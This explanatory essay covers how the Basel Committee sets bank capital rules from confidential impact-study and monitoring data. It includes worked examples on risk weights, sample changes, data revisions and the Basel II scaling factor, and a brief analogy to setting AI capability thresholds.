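# How the Basel Committee sets bank rules from confidential data, and whether AI thresholds could be set the same way

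## Bank capital rules and the need for private data

Central banks and bank supervisors agree international standards for banks through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its best-known standards set how much loss-absorbing funding a bank must have. The Committee has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, including the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the People's Bank of China, according to its *Organisation and governance*. Its secretariat is at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries founded the Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Bankhaus Herstatt disrupted currency and banking markets.

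The Committee cannot oblige a bank to do anything. The Basel Committee's *Charter* states, "Its decisions do not have legal force." They take effect because members commit to writing each standard into national law by an agreed date. Members decide by consensus. The standards are minimums, so any country may set stricter rules, but some adopt the standards more slowly. The Committee finished its latest large reform in 2017 and meant it to start in January 2022, a date it later moved to January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), the United States still had only a proposal for its own version in July 2026.

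The Basel Committee has issued three generations of capital standards. Basel I, of 1988, followed the Latin American debt crisis and required banks to have capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Basel II, of 2004, tied the requirement more closely to risk, in part by letting banks use their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default. Banks entered the financial crisis of 2007–09 with too much debt and too few liquid assets. Basel III, of 2010, required more and better capital and added rules on liquidity. According to the Committee, many people lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios at the height of the crisis, and the 2017 reforms that completed Basel III put limits on the banks' own estimates.

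### Capital, risk weights and the capital ratio

A bank funds its loans and securities partly with deposits and borrowing and partly with its owners' money. Capital is roughly the owners' part, the value of the bank's assets minus what it owes. It is not cash set aside, although people in the field talk of banks "holding" it. When a borrower defaults, the bank's assets and capital shrink by the same amount, but the bank still owes its depositors the full amount. Once the capital is gone, further losses fall on creditors or on whoever insures the deposits.

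Regulators grade capital by how dependably it absorbs losses. The highest grade, Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), consists mainly of common shares and retained earnings (past profits the bank has not paid out). The next grade, Additional Tier 1, consists of instruments with no fixed maturity. The lowest, Tier 2, includes debt that ranks behind deposits.

The requirement is a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets (RWA). To calculate RWA, a bank multiplies each exposure by a risk weight, a percentage that is low for safe assets and high for risky ones, and adds up the results. (Banks also add amounts for trading losses and for operational failures such as fraud, which the example below leaves out.) The minimums in the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* are CET1 of 4.5% of RWA, Tier 1 capital of 6% and total capital of 8%. These overlap, so a bank whose capital is all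 CET1 meets all three by reaching 8%. There is also a buffer of 2.5% on top of the minimums. A bank that dips into the buffer can stay in business, but its supervisor restricts its dividends and share buybacks.

Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000 and debts of 934, so its capital is 66, all of it CET1. The current weights in the table are the ones US rules give to government bonds, most first mortgages and most corporate loans. The amounts and the proposal to raise the mortgage weight to 75% are made up.

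| Asset | Amount | Current weight | Current RWA | Proposed weight | Proposed RWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 200 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 400 | 50% | 200 | 75% | 300 |
| Corporate loans | 400 | 100% | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 600 | | 700 |

Under the current weights, the bank's capital ratio is 66/600, or 11%. The 8% minimum requires 48 in capital and the buffer raises that to 63, so the bank has 3 to spare. Under the proposal, the ratio falls to 66/700, or about 9.4%. The minimum rises to 56, or 73.5 with the buffer, so the bank is 7.5 short. Although its borrowers are no riskier than before, the bank would have to sell new shares, retain profits or shed assets to keep paying dividends freely.

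A bank's minimum required capital (MRC) is the amount of capital it must hold under a rule. Here it has risen by a sixth, or 16.7%, and impact studies report this percentage change. A regulator could have reached the same 56 by leaving the weights alone and raising the minimum ratio from 8% to about 9.3%. So nobody can judge whether a minimum ratio is strict without knowing how banks compute the denominator.

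### Two ways to compute a risk weight

Under the standardised approach, a bank takes the weight from a table set by the regulator. Most banks worldwide use this approach for credit risk. In the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, for instance, a loan to another bank rated AA– or better carries a base weight of 20%, and a loan to one rated below B– carries 150%. An outsider who knew the exposures and the ratings could repeat the calculation.

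The alternative is an internal model, which a bank may use only if its supervisor approves. For credit risk, the bank estimates the probability that borrowers of a given grade will default within a year. In the advanced version it also estimates how much they will owe at that point and what share of it the bank will lose (the "loss given default"). The bank does not choose the formula that turns these estimates into a weight; the Committee does. The reasoning is in the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). A lender should cover its average losses out of income and provisions, as a cost of doing business. Capital is for the very bad year, and the formula aims at a level that losses should exceed only one year in a thousand. Leaving aside an adjustment for the length of the loan, it comes to this:

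capital charge = loss given default × (default rate in the very bad year − average default rate)

The bank supplies the average default rate, and the formula derives the bad-year rate from it. Suppose the invented bank estimates average defaults on its mortgages at 1% a year and loss given default at 20%, and the formula sets the correlation between borrowers at 0.15 (all illustrative numbers). The bad-year default rate is then about 11%, which is 10 percentage points above the average. The capital charge is 20% of that difference, or 2% of the exposure. Since capital has to be 8% of RWA, a 2% charge means a risk weight of 25%. If the bank had estimated average defaults at 0.5%, the weight would have been about 16%. On 400 of mortgages, the two estimates give RWA of 100 and 62, compared with 200 from the table.

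Whether 1% or 0.5% is more accurate depends on the payment history of this bank's customers and on how the bank grades them. The bank has those records and its supervisor can inspect them, but investors and supervisors in other countries can't. Banks must publish a good deal about their risks, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the public still lacks full information on the risk weight given to each asset.

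Banks also have a reason to prefer the lower number, because a lower capital requirement frees money for more profitable uses. The argument for internal models is that they should measure risk more accurately than a table can. But the Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) cites a range of studies that found differences in RWA between banks too large to be explained by the riskiness of their portfolios. I doubt that gaming explains all of these differences, because some kinds of loan default so rarely that two honest modellers could reach very different estimates.

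### Why published accounts are not enough

Choosing the numbers in a rule is called calibration. The 8%, the 50% for mortgages and the one year in a thousand were all calibrated, and none of them can be derived from theory. In the Basel Committee's *Calibrating regulatory minimum capital requirements and capital buffers* (2010), a working group explained why calibration is difficult. Nobody can directly observe the level of capital at which creditors stop trusting a bank. The level that markets demand may itself reflect existing rules, so using what banks hold today to set the rules is partly circular. The group therefore combined many imperfect estimates, most of them from past losses.

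However, the group had to divide past losses by RWA as Basel I or Basel II defined it, while the reform under discussion was about to change the definitions of both RWA and capital. If the invented bank once lost 30, that was 5% of its RWA under the current weights but only 4.3% under the proposed ones. To use that loss in setting the new rule, someone has to calculate the bank's RWA under the new definitions.

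Public accounts seldom allow that, because a proposed rule sorts assets into categories that no bank yet reports. The 2017 reforms, for example, replaced flat weights on property loans with more detailed ones. Suppose a proposal gives a weight of 40% to mortgages worth up to 80% of the property's value, and 80% to mortgages above that line (the weights are again invented). Two banks each publish a balance sheet showing mortgages of 400 and corporate loans of 400. One has 100 of its mortgages above the line, so its mortgage RWA stays at 200 and its requirement does not change. The other has 300 above the line, so its mortgage RWA rises to 280 and its minimum required capital rises from 48 to 54.4, an increase of 13%. Because their balance sheets could be identical, only someone with the loan files can tell which bank would need more capital.

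In a quantitative impact study, the banks do that sorting. They compute what the proposed rule would require of them, fill in a common template and send it to their national supervisors, who pass the data to the Committee's secretariat. The Committee ran such studies in 2001, 2002, 2005 and 2010, according to its *Overview of Basel II impact studies*. Banks took part in the 2010 study voluntarily and confidentially, and the Committee published totals, averages and distributions from which no reader should be able to recover one bank's figures. Confidentiality matters to a bank because news that it would fall short of a coming rule could frighten its investors.

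National regulators also need data that banks don't publish. For their 2026 capital proposals, the US agencies combined public information with a special collection of data from banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Special Collection Aggregate Release* (2026).

A cruder rule can reduce the need for private data. Basel III includes a leverage ratio, which requires Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, whatever their risk. Outsiders can check it more easily because it has no risk weights. But it treats a government bond and a risky corporate loan alike, so on its own it would encourage banks to choose the riskier asset. The Committee uses it as a backstop to the risk-weighted ratio, which still needs private data.

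### Evidence from the firms that the rule will bind

The rule-writers therefore depend on data from the firms they are about to regulate, and those firms have a stake in the result. A bank gains from a low RWA figure when it reports under a rule already in force, but it may gain from a high one when it answers an impact study, because banks can more easily get a proposal softened if it looks very expensive. A draft rule contains many terms that nobody has yet interpreted, and a bank can, without falsifying anything, read each one in the way that makes the proposal look expensive. In the mortgage example, putting 50 of doubtful cases above the line instead of below it adds 20 to RWA.

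Supervisors can check for such exaggeration. They routinely examine banks' books, and they can question an odd answer or compare it with those of similar banks. A bank's later reports under the final rule could also reveal that it exaggerated, but by then the Committee will have fixed the number. Outside readers see only the aggregates, so they must trust that somebody checked the data behind them.

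AI policy faces a comparable problem. Governments and developers set thresholds for training computation or dangerous abilities, above which a model needs stronger safeguards. Developers hold much of the evidence on where to set these thresholds. An international body that wanted to choose one would have to ask developers for measurements that they do not yet publish in a common form.

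## The half-yearly Basel III monitoring exercise

Twice a year, the Basel Committee collects data from a sample of banks to see what Basel III requires of them. Each bank calculates its capital and liquidity ratios under the rules its country applies now, and again as if the final version of Basel III already applied in full, which should happen on 1 January 2028. The Committee has published the results since 2012. It had chosen the first Basel III minimums after its 2010 study, and the new exercise tracked their effect. The Committee also uses the exercise to prepare new rules by adding worksheets on policies it is still working on, according to its *Basel III monitoring and QIS*. Because the exercise repeats, outsiders can see how much a published figure changes when the Committee reports it again.

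### From a bank's loan files to a published average

On its website, the Committee publishes the workbook that banks fill in, along with instructions, answers to frequently asked questions and a specification of the data-quality checks. The workbook has a fixed place for every number, so that banks in Indonesia and Canada report the same quantities. The published answers give every bank the same reading of an unclear term, and supervisors can point to them, so banks have less room to pick the reading that suits them.

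The checks are meant to catch mistakes visible inside the workbook. For example, a check might compare a total with the sum of its parts, or flag a bank whose entries are a thousand times too large because it used the wrong unit. The checks can't detect loans that a bank has consistently put in the wrong category.

Suppose the invented bank with assets of 1,000 takes part, and the 75% mortgage weight is the final rule. The bank applies both sets of rules to its loan files, gets RWA of 600 and 700, and sends both figures to its national supervisor with the exposures used to calculate them. If the bank has put mortgages in the wrong category, somebody is most likely to notice at this stage, because the supervisor can inspect the loan files.

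National supervisors pass the data to the secretariat, and the Quantitative Impact Study Group analyses them. The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) lists the group's members, who represent 26 countries and territories and the European Central Bank, and its observers from bodies such as the European Commission. A member of the secretariat chairs the group. Supervisors and banks can send revisions quite late. For the report of 24 March 2026, which covers data for June 2025, the Committee took in revisions until 3 February.

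The public therefore sees results about nine months after the reporting date. The Committee publishes them as a short report and a set of online dashboards, which now hold the detailed analysis that used to be in the report. Since October 2025, readers have been able to download the data behind the dashboards, according to the Basel Committee's *Basel III risk-based capital ratios increase* (2025). The report gives some results separately for Europe, the Americas and the rest of the world. The Committee updates the dashboards when banks resubmit old data, so their figures may soon differ from those in the report.

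### Confidential and partly voluntary

The Committee describes its sources as "voluntary and confidential submissions" from banks and their supervisors. A bank's own supervisor sees its figures. The analysts who pool the data also need more than national totals, because they count the banks that fall below a minimum and follow the same banks from one date to the next. Each submission must therefore carry either the bank's name or a code that stays the same across dates.

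Using a code in place of its name would do little to hide a bank from the analysts. There are only 29 G-SIBs (global systemically important banks, whose failure would harm the whole system), and anyone who knows the industry could recognise one from its country and the size of its balance sheet. The analysts also include people from outside the secretariat, since some of the group's national representatives belong to a team that supports the analysis there. Confidentiality therefore has to depend mainly on the conduct of officials from many countries. These officials already share other sensitive information about banks, which presumably makes a bank more willing to trust them.

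Although the exercise is described as voluntary, some banks may have to take part. The Committee can only ask for data, but a country can require its banks to provide them, and the Committee notes that mandatory national collections may also feed into the report. A bank in one country might therefore be free to decline while a competitor elsewhere has to fill in much the same workbook by law. Even a bank that is free to decline may feel pressure to take part, because the request comes from the authority that examines its books and approves its internal models.

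Mixing compulsory and voluntary reporting affects the results. Where participation is voluntary, a bank can leave the sample or skip the parts of the workbook that are laborious or embarrassing. Countries that compel their banks to report then have more weight in the averages than they would if every bank took part. The published averages do not separate compulsory from voluntary data, so readers can't measure this effect.

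### What the calculation leaves out

The headline figure is the average change in Tier 1 minimum required capital. The Committee measures it at the "target level", which is the 6% minimum plus the 2.5% buffer, any G-SIB surcharge and certain other requirements. For the invented bank, which has no surcharge, the target level is 8.5% of RWA. Its requirement goes from 51 to 59.5, again a rise of 16.7%.

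The exercise measures this change from the rules that the bank's own country applies on the reporting date, so the change shrinks towards zero as the country adopts the final rules. Banks in the European Union first reported under the EU's version of the final rules, for everything except market risk (the risk of trading losses), in the data for June 2025. If the average reaches zero in 2028, it will mean that countries have finished adopting the rules, not that the rules had no effect on banks.

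Banks also calculate both figures from the balance sheet they had on the reporting date. The Committee makes no assumption about their later profits or how they would respond to the rules. This avoids forecasting and keeps the calculation the same for every bank, but banks do respond. The invented bank was 7.5 short of its requirement and buffer under the proposed weights. If it lets mortgages worth 100 be repaid without making new ones, and uses the money to repay its own debt, its RWA falls from 700 to 625. It then needs 65.6 of capital and has 66, so it is no longer short even though it has raised no new capital, but people who wanted a mortgage from it have had to look elsewhere.

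Assuming a fixed balance sheet therefore tends to overstate how much capital banks will have to raise, and it gives no estimate of the effect on lending. The Basel Committee warns in *Basel III liquidity indicators increase slightly* (2026) that, for this reason, its results may not be comparable with the industry's own estimates. The Committee and the industry can disagree about the cost of a rule even when both have calculated correctly.

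The exercise also excludes Pillar 2, the part of the framework under which a supervisor can require extra capital from a particular bank after reviewing its risks. Suppose the invented bank's supervisor already requires 3 under Pillar 2 for operational risk, which includes fraud and system failures. A new rule then covers the same risk for all banks, and the supervisor drops its requirement. The bank needs as much capital as before, but the exercise counts the new 3 and not the old 3, so it shows a rise from 51 to 54, or 5.9%. The Committee accepts that its figures for operational risk may overstate the change in this way.

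### Results for the end of 2025

The Committee published its latest results on 23 September 2026. *Basileia III* (Teixeira Alves, 2026), an article in the Portuguese newspaper *Jornal Económico*, gives these figures for Group 1 banks, the internationally active banks with Tier 1 capital above €3 billion.

| Group 1 banks | June 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 ratio under current rules | 13.9% | 13.9% |
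| CET1 ratio under the final rules | 13.4% | 13.6% |
| Change in Tier 1 minimum required capital | +1.7% | +2.2% |
| Total capital shortfall | €0.9 billion | €1.2 billion |
| Leverage ratio | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | 134.8% | 136.6% |
| Net stable funding ratio | 123.9% | 123.3% |
| Total assets | €58.9 trillion | €69.2 trillion |

The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's liquid assets with the cash it could lose in 30 days of stress. The net stable funding ratio compares the bank's stable funding with the amount required for its assets. Both have a minimum of 100%, and every bank in the sample was above it.

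On these figures, large banks are nearly ready for the final rules. Their shortfall of €1.2 billion is tiny compared with their CET1 capital of about €3 trillion. The Committee attributes the rise in the average change from 1.7% to 2.2% mainly to a larger sample. The assets in the table support that explanation, since they grew by 17% in six months, far faster than large banks normally grow.

The change was sharper for the G-SIBs. *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025* (Mok, 2026) reports that their average rose to 1.8%, the highest since 2023. A change in the number of banks behind the average could have contributed to this rise, even though all 29 G-SIBs were already in the June 2025 sample, because not every bank fills in every part of the workbook. For example, only 14 G-SIBs gave data on total loss-absorbing capacity (capital plus debt that can absorb losses when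 a bank fails) for June 2025, compared with 20 in the results for December 2024.

Regions can also differ widely even when the average is near 2%. The figures below come from the Basel Committee's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 31 December 2024* (2025) and *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2025*.

| Change in Tier 1 minimum required capital, Group 1 | December 2024, as corrected in November 2025 | June 2025 |
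|---|---|---|
| Europe | +2.5% | +1.0% |
| Americas | +0.9% | –1.7% |
| Rest of the world | +1.1% | +3.9% |
| All | +1.4% | +1.7% |

A fall in Europe was to be expected once European Union banks had begun to report under the final rules. The negative figure for the Americas means that the final Basel rules would, on average, require less capital from the banks sampled there than their present national rules do. That average covers only 13 banks, compared with 28 in Europe and 44 in the rest of the world, so a few large banks could change it substantially. The increase in the rest of the world is harder to explain, because progress in adopting the rules should have lowered the figure. Changes in the sample or the data may have outweighed that effect.

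The headline change is also a net figure. For June 2025, the risk-based rules alone added 2.6%, and a reduction of 0.9 percentage points in leverage ratio requirements offset part of that. A bank has to satisfy both kinds of rule, so the leverage ratio raises its requirement only when it demands more than the risk-based rules do. For example, if a bank needs 40 units of capital under the risk-based rules and 45 under the leverage ratio, it needs 45 in all, and the leverage ratio accounts for the last 5. If new risk weights raise the 40 to 44, the bank still needs 45, but the leverage ratio now accounts for only 1. An industry group could truthfully publish the risk-based increase of 4, while a regulator could truthfully publish a net change of zero.

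### How the sample changes

The Committee's time series begin in June 2011, but the banks included in them have changed. The figures for June 2021 come from *BCBS data show stable capital ratios and improved liquidity ratios for banks*, an account of that round by the trade site Finadium.

| Reporting date | All banks | Group 1 | Of which G-SIBs | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 172 | 110 | 30 | 62 |
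| December 2024 | 176 | 116 | 29 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 150 | 101 | 29 | 49 |

The sample shrank by 26 banks, about one in seven, between the last two dates. The Committee gave no reason in its press release or its highlights. Banks take part voluntarily, so they can drop out, and they may see less point in filling in a long workbook about hypothetical rules when the real ones are in force. Similarly, in March 2026 the European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank regulation in the European Union, replaced its own Basel III monitoring report with a dashboard on the Union's new banking laws, according to Mondo Visione's *The European Banking Sector Enters Period Of Geopolitical Uncertainty* (2026). That change came too late to explain the June 2025 sample, though the same shift in priorities might have begun earlier.

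The Committee reports that coverage is very high for the largest banks, in Group 1, and reaches 100% in some countries. Coverage of Group 2 is lower and varies by country. Group 2 includes every bank that doesn't qualify for Group 1, so the 49 that reported are a very small part of it, and their averages may be a poor guide to small banks in general.

An average can change when banks join or leave the sample, even if no bank's own figures have changed. In this invented example, three banks report how much capital they need now and how much they would need under the final rules.

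| Bank | Required now | Required under the final rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 102 | +2.0% |
| B | 100 | 101 | +1.0% |
| C | 50 | 60 | +20.0% |
| All three | 250 | 263 | +5.2% |
| A and B only | 200 | 203 | +1.5% |

If all three banks report in December and C drops out before June, the average falls from 5.2% to 1.5%. The fall comes entirely from losing the most affected bank, but a newspaper might report that the rules had become much less costly.

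The Committee deals with this by publishing some results for a balanced data set, which contains only the banks that reported throughout the period. In the example, the balanced set is A and B, and its average is 1.5% on both dates. This makes comparisons over time fairer, but it leaves out banks like C, which face an increase of 20%. The unbalanced data set contains every bank that reported on a given date, so it gives a fuller picture of that date.

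The two data sets can show opposite trends. The Committee announced in March 2026 that net stable funding ratios had increased in the first half of 2025. The average for the unbalanced sample of Group 1 banks rose from 122.8% to 123.8%, but the average for the balanced set fell from 122.3% to 122.1%. So the rise came from outside the balanced set, either because the list of banks had changed or because banks with shorter records had improved.

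More worryingly, three Group 1 banks were below the 100% minimum for the liquidity coverage ratio in December 2024, with a combined shortfall of €17.8 billion. Two of them, which accounted for €16.0 billion, were in the balanced set. Six months later, the Committee reported that every bank was above 100%. But its new balanced set had no shortfall in December 2024 either, even though the Committee still counted three banks below the minimum on that date. The two banks must therefore have left the balanced set, most likely because they had stopped reporting. If they did stop, the published results don't show whether they got back above the minimum.

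### The correction of November 2025

On 23 October 2025, the Committee published its results for December 2024. The final rules would raise the Tier 1 requirement of Group 1 banks by 2.1% on average, up from 1.8% six months earlier, according to Finadium's *BIS reports mixed results across capital and liquidity ratios in H2 2024*. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *Basel III reforms expected to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%* that the projected impact had increased again, and pointed to the output floor, which limits how far internal models can reduce a bank's RWA.

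Less than four weeks later, on 18 November, the Committee republished the results. One jurisdiction, which it did not name, had sent corrected data, and the average was now 1.4%, a decrease from 1.8% instead of the increase first reported.

Since this is an average over 84 banks in many countries, the error in the original data must have been large. For illustration, if the jurisdiction's banks accounted for a tenth of the group's required capital, their own average must have been about 7 percentage points too high to raise the total by 0.7 points. If they accounted for a fifth, it must have been 3.5 points too high. The national supervisor and the secretariat had both handled these figures, and the public checks did not catch the error. It seems to have done little harm, because no bank's requirement depends on this average. But if the Committee had been using the October data to calibrate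 a rule, it would have started from an estimate 50% higher than the corrected one.

In March 2026, the Committee revised the corrected figure again, putting the change for December 2024 at 2.8%, twice its November figure. It gave two general reasons why earlier values might differ, saying that some banks had updated their data and that it had begun to include additional national requirements that apply to all banks in a country. In the same revision, it raised the capital shortfall of Group 1 banks in December 2024 from zero to €2.4 billion.

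| Date of publication | Change for December 2024 | Compared with | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2025 | +2.1% | +1.8% in June 2024 | Rising |
| 18 November 2025 | +1.4% | +1.8% in June 2024 | Falling |
| 24 March 2026 | +2.8% | +1.7% in June 2025 | Falling afterwards |

The revision also affected whether the next result looked like a rise or a fall. The Committee announced that the impact had fallen to 1.7% in June 2025 because countries were making progress in adopting the rules. Compared with the November figure of 1.4%, 1.7% would have been a rise. The Committee was right to compare figures on the same basis, but readers who remembered the earlier release could reasonably have been confused.

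Revisions of this size have happened before. The Committee first put the impact for June 2023 at 4.9%, according to Finadium, and revised it to 2.4% in its next release, according to Mondo Visione. Changes of a few tenths of a percentage point from one half-year to the next therefore deserve little attention, at least until later rounds confirm them.

An outsider probably could not have spotted the October error from the headline figure, because an increase of 0.3 points was unremarkable for this series and the output floor offered a believable explanation. Anyone can read the specification of the data checks, but outsiders can't run them without the banks' submissions. A bank could check its own entries but not those of the other 83. An analyst who had saved the October figures could have compared them with the corrected regional averages and perhaps worked out which region the jurisdiction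 was in, but only after the Committee had announced the mistake.

Outsiders can find errors where published numbers contradict each other. The corrected results for December 2024 still refer to 176 banks, but the 116 in Group 1 and 59 in Group 2 add up to 175. In the March 2026 report, the text gives the G-SIBs' shortfall in loss-absorbing capacity under the current framework as €3.2 billion, but the table beside it gives €24.6 billion for that framework and €3.2 billion for the final one. Outsiders can't detect bad data from a whole jurisdiction this way, because the published totals can all add up correctly and still be wrong.

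## The Basel II impact studies and the 1.06 scaling factor

Between 2001 and 2006, the Basel Committee used the Basel II impact studies to choose numbers in the rule. Errors in these studies mattered more than errors in the half-yearly monitoring because they could lead the Committee to set a requirement badly.

According to the text of the new standard, *Basel II* (2004), the Basel Committee wanted to "broadly maintain the aggregate level" of capital requirements while giving banks a reason to adopt more advanced ways of measuring risk. So it used the studies to adjust the new formulas until they produced roughly the same total as Basel I, not to find out how much capital would make banks safe.

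For credit risk, Basel II offered banks the standardised approach and two kinds of internal model, foundation and advanced. In the simpler foundation version, supervisors set every input except the probability of default. The incentive would work only if a typical bank needed less capital under the foundation version than under the standardised approach, and less still under the advanced version.

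### Adjusting the proposals, 2001–2003

The second study (QIS 2) followed a smaller one in 2000. According to the Basel Committee's *Results of the Second Quantitative Impact Study* (2001), 138 banks from 25 countries took part, but only 55 provided complete figures for the foundation version and 22 for the advanced one. The proposals missed both aims. For Group 1 banks in the Group of Ten (G10) countries, requirements would have risen by 24% under the foundation version and 18% under the standardised approach, so a bank would have needed more capital if it measured its risks better. Most of the increase in credit risk requirements came from corporate loans. Many banks blamed the formula, which raised the risk weight steeply as the probability of default rose.

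The Committee flattened that curve, gave more credit for collateral and provisions, and tested the changes on 38 large banks in a study it called QIS 2.5. The average increase under the foundation version dropped from 24% to 2%, according to the Basel Committee's *Results of Quantitative Impact Study 2.5* (2002). Individual results still ranged from a fall of 35% to a rise of 52%. Banks had less than a month to answer, and some filled gaps with estimates. The 2% also included an assumed charge for operational risk, set at 10% of current requirements. The Committee had originally planned on 20% but decided that this was too much.

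The third study (QIS 3) was far larger, with more than 350 banks in 43 countries. The Basel Committee sent out a workbook, instructions and a detailed text of the proposed rules in October 2002. The proposals left some choices to national authorities, so each supervisor filled in a checklist to make sure its banks all assumed the same options. The Committee soon had to replace the workbook because some links between worksheets and a few formulae were wrong.

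The Basel Committee published the QIS 3 results on 5 May 2003, after changing some of its proposals in response to the results and adjusting the figures to reflect those changes. *QIS3 results released by Basel Committee*, a report on the trade site Risk.net, noted that one change lowered the standardised risk weight for home mortgages to 35%. The QIS 3 figures below come from the Committee's *Supplementary Information on QIS3* (2003).

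| Change in required capital, G10 Group 1 banks | Standardised | Foundation | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| QIS 2 (2001) | +18% | +24% | +5% |
| QIS 2.5 (2002) | not tested | +2% | not tested |
| QIS 3 (2003) | +11% | +3% | –2% |

The incentive now ran in the right direction, and total capital requirements for banks using internal models were close to the old ones. Danièle Nouy, the Committee's secretary general, called the results "quite convincing", but Institutional Investor's *Basel under threat* reported that few people shared her optimism.

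There were good reasons for doubt. Only 74 of the banks in QIS 3 completed the advanced version. The published G10 figures were simple averages across countries, so a small country's banks counted as much as America's, which made the figures a poor way to check whether a worldwide total had changed. Finextra's *Data quality key to Basel benefits* reported that regulators criticised the banks' record-keeping. *Basel's Third Quantitative Impact Study* (2003), a set of slides on the results for the 22 American banking groups that took part, said that supervisors had not reviewed the data and that results for individual banks could have large margins of error.

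### Solving for the multiplier

Until then, the formula for internal models required capital for the whole loss in a very bad year. After further comments from the industry, the Committee removed average losses from the charge, as Deutsche Bundesbank's *New capital requirements for credit institutions (Basel II)* (2004) explains. For the invented bank's mortgages, this cuts the charge by about 9%, from 2.2% of the exposure (20% of the bad-year default rate of 11%) to 2%.

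The treatment of provisions changed at the same time. A bank whose provisions were smaller than its expected losses had to subtract the gap from its capital, while a bank with a surplus could count some of it as capital. Together these changes reduced the total requirement, and the Committee wanted to reverse that reduction. It preferred to keep decisions about the overall level of the requirement separate from the design of the formulas, so instead of recalculating every formula it chose a single multiplier, which does not change the relative weights of different loans.

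The multiplier, or scaling factor, applies only to credit risk requirements that come from internal models. Let M be those requirements before scaling, F everything else that the new rules require, and T the total under the old rules. The factor s must satisfy:

s × M + F = T, so s = (T – F) / M

Suppose a group of banks needs 1,000 of capital under the old rules. Under the new rules, its internal models give 800, and operational risk and other items add 152. The new total is 952, which is 4.8% below the old one. To bring the total back to 1,000, the 800 has to be multiplied by (1,000 – 152) / 800 = 1.06. This factor is larger than 1,000/952, or 1.05, because it applies only to the 800 and not to the whole total. These numbers are invented, and chosen so that the factor matches the real one.

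The Basel Committee announced its own 1.06 scaling factor on 11 May 2004 in *Consensus achieved on Basel II proposals* (2004), as its current best estimate. It had used QIS 3 data adjusted for the new treatment of expected losses. But banks had completed QIS 3 before that change, so they had not calculated their requirements under the final formulas. The Committee acknowledges that some of its analyses after QIS 3 relied on approximations because data were missing. Neither the announcement nor the standard gives the totals behind the factor, so a reader can't repeat the calculation from them.

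The 1.06 factor may also have been too low to meet the Committee's own target. A year earlier, the Committee had said that QIS 3 tended to overstate requirements, partly because banks could not identify all the credit lines that they were free to cancel and that needed no capital. An overstated M makes the factor too small. If 40 of the 800 in the example disappears once banks have cleaned up their records, the right factor is 848/760, or about 1.12, and a factor of 1.06 leaves the total 4% below target. The Committee may have corrected for this, but the only adjustment it mentioned was the one for expected losses.

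Banks that overstated their capital requirements in the study would therefore have helped to lower the factor. The published results show no sign that banks did this deliberately, but cautious guesses made where data were missing would have had the same effect.

In addition to the factor, the Committee set temporary floors and planned to check the calibration again before the rules took effect. For a bank using internal models, the capital requirement could not fall below 90% of its level under the old rules in 2008, or 80% in 2009. Banks on the foundation version, which could start earlier, had a floor of 95% in 2007.

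### The American study of 2004

The rules had changed after QIS 3, so several countries ran their own studies, known collectively as QIS 4. Germany, South Africa and the United States did so in 2004, and Japan ran a field test in 2005. The Committee supplied a template, which each country adapted.

The American results worried the regulators who had asked for them. *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006), which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued with the three other federal bank regulators, covers 26 institutions. Their combined capital requirement would have fallen by 15.5% under Basel II. The median fall was larger, at 26%, because the biggest institutions tended to have smaller falls. For Tier 1 capital, the combined fall was 22% and the median 31%. These figures leave out the 1.06 scaling factor, but multiplying the whole combined requirement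 by 1.06 would still have left it about 10% below the old one.

| Type of lending | Change in required capital | Average risk weight, middle half of institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, banks and governments | –22% | 21% to 54% |
| Home equity credit lines | –74% | 9% to 34% |
| Other home mortgages | –61% | 8% to 24% |
| Credit cards | +66% | 77% to 132% |

Even among the middle half of institutions, one's average weight for a type of loan could be two or three times another's. To test whether some institutions simply had safer customers, the regulators asked a subset of institutions about large corporate loans that several banks shared. Institutions assigned significantly different amounts of capital to the same loan, and some consistently assigned less than others. The regulators then asked about mortgages with identical features, such as a borrower's credit score of 720 and a loan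 worth 80% of the property, and still found material differences. They gave no figures for either comparison, but later tests on identical portfolios measured such gaps.

The regulators concluded that differences in customers mattered less than differences in data and methods. They attributed the results mainly to a good economy, unfinished models and the freedom the rule gave banks, but could not say how much each contributed.

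The economy affects capital requirements through a bank's internal grades. A borrower whom the bank grades 5 in good times may slip to 7 in a recession. The worse grade carries a higher probability of default, so the formula requires more capital. The regulators and some banks estimated that requirements for certain portfolios could rise or fall by 20% or more over a business cycle like the recent American ones. In QIS 3, which used data from the weaker economy of 2002, the fall in requirements for American banks had been only 6%, although the rules and the sample also differed.

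Unfinished models distorted the results in both directions. Basel II required at least five to seven years of data, including a downturn, and many institutions had less. Only a handful adjusted their loss estimates for a downturn, and even fewer included the cost of recovering money from defaulters. These gaps made requirements look too low. But few institutions could identify all the loans on which collateral or guarantees would have reduced the requirement, and some that lacked data chose cautious estimates. The regulators could not tell whether the results overstated or understated required capital overall.

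Better systems could fix many of those problems, but the rule would still leave banks with choices. A compliant bank could decide whether to use its own loss records or outside data, which years to include, how to discount money recovered long after a default, and whether its grades responded quickly or slowly to the economy. Two compliant banks could therefore hold different amounts of capital against the same loan. This is a serious problem for calibration, because a single multiplier raises both banks' requirements by the same proportion and does not close the gap between them.

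In April 2005, the regulators postponed their proposed rules to study the results, CFO magazine reported. That September they announced a longer timetable with additional safeguards. Banks would have to go through a transition of several years and would remain subject to the existing leverage ratio and to rules that oblige regulators to step in when a bank's capital runs low. Keeping the leverage ratio was probably the most useful safeguard, because it limited how far a bank's own estimates could reduce its capital requirement.

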